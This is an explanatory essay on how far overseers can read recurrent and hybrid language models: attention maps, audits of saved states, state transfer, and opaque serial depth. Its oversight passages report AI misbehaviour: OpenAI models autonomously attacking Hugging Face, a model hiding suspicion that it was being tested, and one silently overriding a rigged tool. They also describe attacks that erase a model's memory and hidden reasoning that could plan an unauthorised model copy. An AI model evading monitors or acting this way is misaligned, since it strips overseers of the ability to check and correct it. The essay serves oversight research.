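In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen substitute weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so a trained model might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation, and the original weights helped it more than the substitutes did. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked nearly as well as learned ones, which made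 those datasets a poor test of attention.

The two papers disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted attention weights to give the only explanation of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a prediction may have several. The networks they studied also had a recurrent layer before the attention layer, so each position already contained information from its neighbours, and the weight on a position did not apply to just the word there.

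Later researchers changed the attention weights inside trained language models and measured the effects. In 2023, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which sets the attention weights between two chosen positions to zero over several layers. When Endy and colleagues used it on GPT-2, blocking the last token from attending to the subject of a factual sentence lowered the probability of the right answer, mainly when the blocked layers were somewhat past the middle.

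Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, ran a finer test on RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid model with 2 billion parameters. The model had to find a "needle", a short fact hidden in a long text. They read the text normally and changed the weights only while the model wrote its answer:

| Attention weights while answering | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Zero on the needle, unchanged elsewhere | 3.7% |
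| Unchanged on the needle, zero elsewhere | 85.7% |
| Equal on all needle tokens, zero elsewhere | 3.7% |

The weights on the needle were therefore necessary. Their exact values also mattered, since spreading the same average weight evenly over the needle did as much harm as removing it. The jump to 85.7 per cent suggests that the weights on other text distracted the model.

These tests support reading an attention weight as a sign of where the model fetched information, but only in the right head. An investigator can confirm this by removing the weight. An average over all heads is much weaker evidence. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports that averaging largely hides the clear signal from a few heads. Overseers of a recurrent model therefore lose less than the popularity of attention maps might suggest, because raw maps never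 explained a model's behaviour by themselves. They lose more in detection, where a pattern only has to correlate with bad behaviour, and in causal tests, which need a specific link to cut.

### Implicit attention for recurrent layers

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) proposes treating the unrolled weights of a Mamba layer as attention maps. As with attention, each entry gives how much of an earlier token's input reaches a later token's output, but the entries behave differently from attention weights.

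These weights can be negative, and a row needn't add up to one. The meeting that moved from Monday to Friday under an overlapping key shows both, although it uses the delta rule instead of Mamba's. A query of $(1, 0)$ reads Monday and Friday with weights of 0.64 and 0.60, which add up to 1.24. A query of $(0, 1)$ reads them with weights of −0.48 and 0.80, and a negative weight can't be Monday's share of the model's attention. Where old contents fade, as in Mamba, the weights on distant tokens also shrink, and no other token's weight rises to make up for it.

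The number of maps is another problem. A Mamba-1 layer has a separate map for every channel, because each channel's contents fade at their own rates:

| Model | Maps per layer | Layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |

Each Mamba-1 map is a sum of 16 smaller ones, one for each number the channel keeps in the state. Ali and colleagues average the maps over channels before combining layers. This makes the number of maps manageable but can erase information, because weights of 0.6 in one channel and −0.6 in another average to zero. This problem is mostly specific to Mamba-1. Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention give one map per head, so the large hybrids now in use have far fewer maps to inspect.

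*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extended the maps from the recurrence to the rest of the layer, including the short convolution and output gate. It also derived maps for RWKV and for the recurrent layers of Griffin, the design behind RecurrentGemma. In the version of RWKV it covers, the core weights are positive and add up to one, as in ordinary attention, but the output gate then rescales them.

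Like MambaLRP, they treat the factor by which the SiLU function multiplies its input as a constant. For an input of 2 the factor is 0.88, so two tokens that each contributed 1 to the input receive 0.88 each, which adds up to the correct output of 1.76.

### How the maps performed

Both groups tested their maps mainly on image classifiers, where a token is a patch of the picture. They ran the same kind of deletion test that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran on words, blacking out either the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also measured how well the maps outlined the object in the picture.

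The groups built three kinds of explanation from each set of maps. Raw attention averages the maps over the layers, rollout multiplies the layers' maps together to follow paths through the model, and attribution also uses gradients for the predicted class. All figures are percentages. The two removal scores are the classifier's average accuracy as 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels are removed.

| Test | Explanation | Transformer | Mamba, Ali and colleagues' maps | Mamba, Zimerman and colleagues' maps |
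|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Raw attention | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| | Rollout | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| | Attribution | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Raw attention | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| | Rollout | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| | Attribution | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| Pixels correctly assigned to object or background (higher is better) | Raw attention | 59.7 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
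| | Rollout | 66.8 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| | Attribution | 79.3 | 74.7 | 79.6 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most reliable, because both describe a Mamba classifier. Including the rest of the layer improved every score. Most of that gain depends on the convolution and the gate. When Zimerman and colleagues left the convolution out of their map, the attribution method's pixel accuracy fell from 79.6 to 70.0 per cent, and it fell to 75.1 without the gate. Leaving out SiLU made almost no difference.

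The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence. Ali and colleagues warn that these scores can't show that one model is more explainable than another, and suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. The outline test is also limited as a guide for oversight because it gives a map credit for highlighting the object even if the classifier relied on the background.

There is less evidence from text. On a set of school science questions, Zimerman and colleagues' maps beat the earlier ones on both removal-style tests for Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters. The gain was about 2 per cent when they restored the most relevant words first, and 10 to 13 per cent when they removed the least relevant first. They didn't include a transformer in that comparison. They report comparable results for RWKV on film reviews, but give no quantitative test of Griffin's maps.

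### What researchers have done with the maps

Endy and colleagues used implicit attention for causal experiments. For 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as who owns a company, they set chosen entries of the implicit attention maps to zero across nine consecutive layers. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking the link from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle lowered the probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the text, and on the words expressing the relation in its early layers. The Mamba models showed no such dependence on the first token and used the relation words in later layers.

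They also sorted channels by how quickly they fade, which ordinary attention doesn't allow. This was possible because a channel's learned parameters partly determine its fading speed. Blocking only the slowest-fading third had about the same effect as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. An overseer who wants to know what information travels from a subject to an answer could therefore start with the slow channels.

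One result gives reason for caution about this method. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before, and they have no explanation for this. The intervention may have pushed the model into a condition that never occurs in normal use.

Information may also get around a cut link in Mamba. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that the short convolution copies each token's information into the next three positions, so Mamba 2.8B could often still use a token's information after the link from its position was cut. Endy and colleagues reply that their simpler approach reproduces the patterns found in transformers, but that doesn't rule out leaks, which matter to an auditor who needs to be sure that a particular token had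 no influence.

Koren and colleagues used implicit maps to recover the mechanism of a small Mamba trained to recall pairs. The convolution leaves values in place but shifts keys by one position, so the layer compares the current token with the token before each stored value and outputs the value where they match. The induction head in the "Dr Ruiz" example does the same, but it relies on an earlier attention head instead of a convolution. The trained model's implicit map closely matched the ideal map for the task.

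Other researchers have used the maps to improve models. *LongMamba* (2025) uses them to analyse which channels handle distant text. Zimerman and colleagues used theirs to pick out important words and add them to the prompt, which raised a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba's accuracy at recognising sarcasm from 44.5 to 56.2 per cent.

None of this work reproduces the detectors that make attention patterns useful for oversight. LEMON's 16 test models and AlignSentinel's three are all transformers. A classifier could take implicit weights as input, since its inputs don't have to be positive or add up to one. But the software that runs a recurrent layer never computes the table of these weights, so a monitor would have to, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Exact weights can also be a poor guide, as Jiang and colleagues found with video tokens.

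### The attention layers of a hybrid

An overseer of a hybrid can still use ordinary attention patterns in some layers, and these layers do much of the retrieval. When Michalak and Abreu switched off attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba, a larger hybrid, all three scored zero on a needle-in-a-haystack test, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) converted a transformer into a hybrid and found that 11 of its 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of its 492 recurrent heads.

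A few attention heads can matter for more than finding a string. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) tested Zamba2, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, by zeroing the last row of the attention pattern in nine heads. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent (guessing gives 25), while accuracy on tests of stored knowledge stayed at about 70 per cent. This is encouraging for an investigator, because nine rows of attention weights are few enough to read, and they show where the model fetched something that its answer depended on.

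Michalak and Abreu go further and conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Their experiment, which switched off attention, shows that retrieval needs attention but can't rule out that it also needs the recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that removing one early linear-attention layer also destroyed retrieval in the hybrids it studied.

Attention patterns also don't show most of a hybrid's ordinary language processing. Without any attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks such as judging sentiment, which suggests that it does those tasks mostly without attention. A monitor that relies on the remaining patterns might therefore detect the model looking up a password but miss a change in its behaviour caused by the tone of a conversation.

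Some hybrids further limit what attention patterns can show. RecurrentGemma's attention layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, so their patterns contain no weights for older text, even if the recurrent state still carries information from it. Even within the attention range, a weight on a position in a hybrid may reflect earlier text, because the recurrent layers below have already mixed that text into the position's key and value.

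## What an audit of the state can miss

A saved recurrent state contains only what the model has retained from a text, which may be much less than it read. Suppose a company tells an assistant at the start of a long session never to send files outside the firm, and hours later the assistant sends one. An auditor examines the state and finds no sign of the instruction. From the state alone, the auditor can't tell whether the company never gave the instruction, the model read it but later lost it, or the state still contains it in a form the auditor's tool can't read.

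Some parts of a model's state retain more of the past than others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) divides the state of a Mamba-3 model, trained on messages from financial markets, into the contributions of individual messages. Across all layers, the newest message accounts for 58 per cent of the state and the last 50 for 77 per cent, so the paper calls a snapshot "mostly a description of the present". But in layer 3 the newest message accounts for only 10 per cent. Four of that layer's eight heads take between 28 and 66 messages to lose half of the information they hold, while the other four lose it within a single message. An auditor looking for an old instruction would do better to read the heads that retain information longest than to average over the whole model.

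### Rebuilding a text from Mamba's state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested which words Mamba's state retains by training a decoder to reconstruct a passage from that state. An unmodified Mamba model reads the passage, and its final state, including the convolution buffers, becomes the starting state of a second copy, which the researchers train to reproduce the passage token by token. They trained on 282 million tokens from the Pile, Mamba's original training data, with a separate decoder for each passage length. The passage contains no instruction to remember it, so the test is close to ordinary use.

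They scored each rebuilt passage by its overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect match. For the 130-million-parameter model, the score fell from 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. At 256 tokens, it also depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Text (256 tokens, 130-million-parameter model) | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
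| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

In news articles, the decoder left out 50.8 per cent of numbers, more than any other part of speech. Among names, it left out those of organisations most often, at 35.8 per cent. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the rates were lower, at 22.7 per cent for numbers and 12.3 per cent for organisations. These omissions matter because an audit is often about an amount, an account number or a company.

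Wrong numbers can also look correct. In one example, the decoder wrote "57" where the text had "42". When the smallest model's decoder got a number wrong in news text, the error averaged 8.4 times the correct value. The omission rate also misses some errors because it only compares how often a word occurs in the original and decoded text. A decoder that changed "Chen may instruct Ruiz" to "Ruiz may instruct Chen" would score perfectly, because both sentences contain the same words.

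Hossain and colleagues link the losses to rarity in the training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct determiner, such as "the", appears about 16,000 times on average, and each distinct number only 14 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate and numbers the highest. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because punctuation was among the most omitted categories in the largest model, even though each mark appears 584 times on average, more often than the average verb or noun. The common words "with" and "and" were also among the smallest model's 50 most omitted tokens.

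The decoder may account for some of this pattern. It can predict a common word from the surrounding words even if the state has lost it, but it can hardly do this for a number. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also fail to extract a number that the state still holds. The omission rates could therefore be too low for common words and too high for rare ones.

Lack of room is an unlikely cause. The 130-million-parameter Mamba keeps 24,576 numbers in each of its 24 layers, besides the convolution buffers. At 16 bits per number, Jelassi and colleagues' copying limit makes failure likely only for random texts of length

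$$L > \frac{24 \times 24{,}576 \times 16 + 1}{\log_2 50{,}000} \approx 605{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The decoder performed badly at 256 tokens. Mamba learned to predict the next token, which seldom requires an exact record of the last few hundred, so training did little to make it use the available space for one.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that an attacker can write inputs that wipe much of a Mamba model's memory of earlier text. So when a warning is missing from the state, an auditor can't assume it faded by accident.

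### What a text log recovers

These losses matter much less if someone kept the text. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state at any point is a deterministic function of the inputs up to that point. An auditor can therefore replay the log and recover the state as it was just after the warning, or at any other token. A transformer's KV cache can be recovered the same way, so with a complete log, neither design has an advantage in what an auditor can recover.

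An auditor can still use snapshots of the recurrent state to check particular moments without replaying the session. Each snapshot takes up the same space however long the session is, and a long series of them may come to need less storage. *PrefixChain* (2026) reports that successive states resemble each other much as video frames do, and its method stores some states in full and the rest as predictions from their neighbours.

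Replaying a text may not reproduce a model's exact state if the text is divided differently. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) saved and restored the complete state of two Qwen3.5 models on 16 texts each, and the restored models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals. But processing a text in chunks did not give the same result as processing it all at once. Shin's rounding experiments showed that small errors in a state can build up over thousands of tokens, so an auditor who needs the exact state should also record how the server divided the text, or keep snapshots of the state.

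Shortcuts in the serving software can cause a larger mismatch. A server that reuses the KV cache for a shared opening also needs the recurrent state at the end of that opening. Liu and colleagues' SuffixReplay approximates this state by replaying only a sample of recent positions. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it uses at most 512 stored positions or 5 per cent of the shared text's length, whichever is smaller.

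An auditor who replayed the whole log would then find the early instruction in the recurrent state, even though the live system's recurrent state had never contained it. The live model could still have read the instruction from its KV cache. With this shortcut, two Qwen hybrids kept more than 99 per cent of their average performance on long-text tests, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo hybrid kept 91.4 per cent on one test and 95.9 per cent on another. The Qwen models evidently needed little information from much earlier text in their recurrent states to do these tasks.

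### States that travel without their text

Servers already store and transfer recurrent states. LMSYS (2026) describes running Qwen3.8 with one server that processes the prompt and sends the KV cache, recurrent states and convolution windows to another that generates the answer. LMCache, a program that stores model memories for reuse, supports Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention 模型* explains that the program handles a recurrent state as "an opaque page", so it can store and return the state without any information about its contents.

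Whether the text stays attached depends on the system. SGLang, the serving software described in LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), files its saved entries under the token sequences that produced them. *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes caches that instead use hashes, short codes computed from the text. An auditor who suspects a particular text can compute its hash and look for a match, but can't turn a hash back into text. In either case, the operator sees the prompt when it arrives and can keep a separate log.

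Researchers have also combined saved states. *State Soup* (2024) stores Mamba states that each come from examples of one task, retrieves the stored state most similar to a new one, and averages the two. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (Jafari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages states from different documents. Mamba-2 reads each document separately, then starts from the average of the resulting states to answer a question.

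Averaging states worked badly without extra training. With five documents, an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 gave the exact answer to 2.6 per cent of HotpotQA questions, and to 47.8 per cent after Jafari and colleagues trained it to write and read averaged states. Results also fell when they averaged many more states than the model had trained on. A model trained on averages of two states found 87.0 per cent of hidden items in a 4,000-token text split into two parts, but none when they split the text into 32.

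Averaging states makes it even harder to tell where their contents came from. If one document leaves a 4 at some position in the state and another, processed separately, leaves a 0, the average is 2, the same as if both had left a 2. Replaying the documents one after another doesn't reproduce the average, so the auditor needs a record of which documents went in and how the system combined them. This problem mainly affects recurrent models, since Jafari and colleagues found that averaging KV caches worked poorly in a transformer.

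A state can even move to a different model. Villani had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model read 4,096 tokens of a document and gave its memory to a 9-billion-parameter sibling, which read none of them. The recurrent states and convolution buffers have the same shape in both models, so Villani could copy them directly, while a fitted linear map translated the KV cache. A small trained correction then adjusted all three. To measure the result, Villani compared how well the larger model predicted the next 64 tokens:

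| Model and memory | Average prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 9-billion model that read the text itself | 1.913 |
| 9-billion model with the smaller model's memory | 1.989 |
| 4-billion model that read the text itself | 2.042 |
| 9-billion model with no memory of the text | 2.842 |
| 9-billion model with memory of a different document | 3.178 |

The handover gave the larger model 91.8 per cent of the benefit of having read the text. Its own log would start at token 4,097, so an auditor with only that log would see the model using information without being able to tell where it came from. The experiment covers one pair of closely related models and one direction of transfer, and Villani did not test whether the larger model could write long answers from a transferred state.

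Developers have a reason to build such systems, because sending internal memory can work better than sending text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 methods by which AI agents exchange internal numbers, and many of them send KV caches. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), agents that exchanged selected parts of their caches were 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points more accurate on one set of questions than agents that exchanged text, and finished 1.3 to 8 times as fast. Someone could also tamper with a cache, so *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark to check that it arrives intact.

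When the original text is no longer available, a transformer's memory is usually better evidence of it than a recurrent state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same full set of final-layer vectors (one per token), so an auditor with those vectors can in principle identify the exact text. A fixed-size state can't guarantee this for arbitrarily long texts. An agent that sends only part of its cache also loses some of this advantage.

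### Tools for reading a model's memory

The most readable tool auditors now use is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two language models. One turns a residual-stream vector into a short English explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that explanation alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original, which pushes the first model to put the vector's contents into words.

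Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote in it, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. In another test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The explanations also showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested in cases where it had not said so.

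The explanations often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the problem by asking a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. On a scale where 0 means no useful evidence and 100 means a perfect ranking, the language model scored 92 to 100 when given the transcript, but 12 when given the explanations for one model and about 25 when given those for another.

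Denamganaï also proves that for any fact the conversation determines, an explanation can't carry more information than the transcript. The reasoning extends to recurrent states, because the model computes them from the text too. Tools that read internal numbers are therefore most useful for learning facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. In Denamganaï's test, a linear probe found this information in the model's activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

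No one appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for recurrent states. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer known as ceselder, provides an autoencoder for a hybrid model with 48 recurrent layers, but it reads only the residual stream at layer 42. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the public version of Oracle Lens, a related tool that describes activations in short phrases, also reads a single residual-stream vector from the same model. One obstacle to reading the recurrent state is its size, which Liu and colleagues' storage figures imply is roughly 38 million numbers, compared with 5,120 in the residual-stream vector.

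| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text log and replay | The recorded text | The model's internal numbers at every token | Needs the text and the original serving conditions; the numbers still need interpreting |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | One residual-stream vector | A short explanation in English | Invents details; omits the recurrent state and KV cache |
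| State lens (Wang and Reid) | Recurrent states at one token | Ranked single words | Misses most of an 80-word list; omits the KV cache |
| Text decoder (Hossain and colleagues) | The full state of small Mamba models | A rebuilt passage | Loses many numbers and names; tested on at most 256 tokens |

In a hybrid model, none of the tools that work without the text read the KV cache. Shin's hidden codes remained available there even after heavy damage to the recurrent state. Reading only the cache would not be enough either. When Villani transferred the cache without the recurrent states and convolution buffers, the larger model predicted the continuation only slightly better than with no memory. The vocabulary list that identifies words in Pythia's first-layer cache also would not work on these Qwen3.5 models, because three recurrent layers come before their first attention layer.

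## Whether the state allows long unwritten reasoning

Overseers could tolerate a memory they can't fully read if a model still had to write down its important reasoning. Developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it also helps them work out what happened after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. According to one policy expert cited in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026), reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together the events.

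We can expect the written reasoning to be informative for two reasons. First, models learn language by imitating people, so their words should mostly keep their usual meanings. Second, a transformer has to write down some intermediate result when a calculation needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform. Inside a transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, and only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Short calculations can still stay hidden, and a model could in principle write in a secret code.

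A recurrent layer seems to undermine the second reason. After 100,000 tokens, it has updated its state 100,000 times in a row, regardless of what the model wrote. The kind of update determines whether this amounts to 100,000 steps of reasoning.

### Measuring the longest unwritten calculation

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that treats a model's whole run as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each combine at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two sums.

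Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps between points that people can read, such as written tokens. It is measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model, so it doesn't depend on how a computer runs the model. If a shortcut gives the same results in fewer consecutive steps, the depth is calculated from the shortcut.

For a model with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these upper bounds:

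$$\text{transformer: } O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big), \qquad \text{general recurrent network: } O\big((L+T)\log D\big)$$

The $O$ means the bounds leave out constant factors. The logarithms come from sums like the one above. Adding $D$ numbers takes about $\log_2 D$ levels, and attention also adds up values from $T$ tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only about one level per layer in a transformer, but it nearly doubles the depth of a general recurrent network, because the longest chain can pass through every token in turn.

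Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 transformers, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The length of the text accounts for only 120 of the 4,490 steps in the smallest model.

These numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the same 1B model at 1,954. Their rules count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, so they can merge several steps into one. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted in the same way.

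### Why linear updates need few steps

Mamba avoids the bound for general recurrent networks because its updates are linear. Take a state that is a single number $s$. Each token multiplies it by a gate $a$ and adds a write $b$:

$$s_1 = a_1 s_0 + b_1, \qquad s_2 = a_2 s_1 + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,s_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The two updates merge into a single update of the same form, which multiplies by $a_2 a_1$ and adds $a_2 b_1 + b_2$. Neither quantity depends on $s_0$, so a computer can merge neighbouring updates anywhere in the text before computing the state they apply to. The merging is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't affect the result.

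Suppose the gate is always 0.5 and the writes are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The first two updates merge into "multiply by 0.25 and add 4", and the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 3.5". Those two merge into "multiply by 0.0625 and add 4.5". Starting from 0, this gives 4.5. Applying the updates one at a time gives the states 4, 4, 3 and 4.5, ending at the same value. Four updates took two rounds of merging, and 131,072 updates would take 17.

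This works because the layer computes its gates and writes from its input, and not from its own state. It also needs the update to be linear. If each update ends with a function such as tanh, two of them give

$$s_2 = \tanh\big(a_2 \tanh(a_1 s_0 + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

In general, a single gate and write inside one tanh cannot reproduce this, so the description gets longer with every update. A computer could instead tabulate what each update does to every possible state and merge the tables. But a state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has $2^{40{,}960}$ possible values, so the tables would be impossibly large. Sheffield and colleagues exclude such solutions by limiting circuits to $10^{26}$ operations.

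### A worked comparison

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the paper's detailed count of 1,954. With 64 layers, a width of 2,560 and 131,072 tokens, it gives 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248.

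The same method gives rough estimates for other designs. Merging two Mamba updates takes one multiplication and one addition, so 17 rounds add 34 levels to a layer. Merging two delta-rule updates requires multiplying two matrices. With 128 × 128 matrices, as in Qwen3.5, each merge takes one level to multiply, seven to add up the products and one to add the later write. These nine levels per merge add up to 153 over 17 rounds. The table's estimate for a nonlinear recurrence is based on the assumption that each step adds only the 12 levels needed to sum 2,560 numbers.

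| Design (64 layers, width 2,560, 131,072 tokens) | Approximate depth | Multiple of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,250 | 1 |
| Mamba updates in every layer | 7,400 | 1.4 |
| Delta rule in 48 of the 64 layers | 12,600 | 2.4 |
| Nonlinear recurrence | 1,570,000 | 300 |

The Mamba and delta-rule figures are probably somewhat too high, because they add the merging to a full transformer layer. But they are still far closer to the transformer's figure than to the nonlinear recurrence's.

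### Redwood's verdicts

Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that Mamba and DeltaNets, the family of delta-rule models, moderately increase depth, with DeltaNets increasing it somewhat more. They describe Kimi K3's extra depth as "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than if Moonshot AI had reached the same depth by adding layers.

A moderate increase in depth can still be large compared with the usual pace of change. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth in ordinary transformers would grow by a factor of about 1.22 per year if current trends continue, doubling in three to four years. A switch to delta-rule layers could produce a similar increase in one step. Sheffield and colleagues also report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

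Latent reasoning would increase depth much more. In Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a written token. A thousand steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, to about 5.2 million for the transformer in the table. A model can also build up long chains by writing and rereading memories in an unreadable form. A saved recurrent state doesn't create this kind of loop if it returns to the layers it came from, because it only continues the same recurrence.

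Sheffield and colleagues expect high depth to weaken oversight most for tasks that need a long chain of thought, such as planning an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. A model with low depth has to do much of that planning in text. A model with high depth might also write out its plans, but training could more easily remove the habit, since the model wouldn't need the text to finish the task.

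### Doubts about the measure

Depth counts consecutive steps regardless of how much reasoning they could support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open transformer, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps each, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each procedure takes only 16 numbers as input and uses no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth and suggest weighting each chain of steps by the amount of computation along it.

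They consider Kimi K3 a harder case. Most of the extra depth in a delta-rule layer comes from merging updates by a fixed rule. A nonlinear network can apply a new nonlinear step to its state at each token, but a delta-rule layer can't, so its added depth is probably less useful for reasoning than the same depth in extra layers. But unlike DeepSeek's normalisation, these updates use learned parameters and carry a lot of information.

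Low depth also doesn't guarantee readable text. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model learned them from material people can understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols or trained the model to use the old ones as a code for other kinds of data. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate depth before training, and they recommend testing the text separately.

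*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Geoffrey Irving. He asked experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and they told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. If so, a model with a few thousand unwritten steps might already be able to do a good deal of harm without writing down its reasoning. The limit would still show that one design allows more hidden work than another, but not that either is safe.

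### What a state can keep track of silently

Depth shows how long a chain of reasoning could be, but not what the model could do with it. Theorists study what it could do using state tracking, where a text describes a series of changes and the model has to work out the result. In the simplest case, a light switch is off at first and gets flipped many times, and the model has to work out whether it ends up on or off.

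One number is enough to track the switch if each flip replaces $s$ with $1 - s$, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. But this multiplies the old state by −1, and Mamba's gates lie between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that models with such gates can't track the switch over arbitrarily long texts. After enough flips, the state settles or grows in one direction, and at limited precision it becomes the same for odd and even numbers of flips. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed gates as low as −1, the accuracy of simple recurrent models rose from chance to 100 per cent on sequences up to six times as long as those in training.

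Following a ball under five shuffled cups is harder. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that neither Mamba nor a transformer can do this for every length with a fixed number of layers, assuming a widely accepted but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. In the paper's experiments on a closely related problem, both needed more layers as the sequences grew. A single layer was enough at every length tested for a traditional nonlinear recurrent network and for a linear one whose whole update matrix depended on the input.

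Delta-rule layers nearly have this ability. Suppose two places in the state hold 3 and 7, and a token's key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which picks out the difference between them. Erasing at full strength removes the difference and leaves 5 and 5. If the layer subtracts twice as much, it reverses the difference and leaves 7 and 3, swapping the two values. A series of such swaps can follow the cups.

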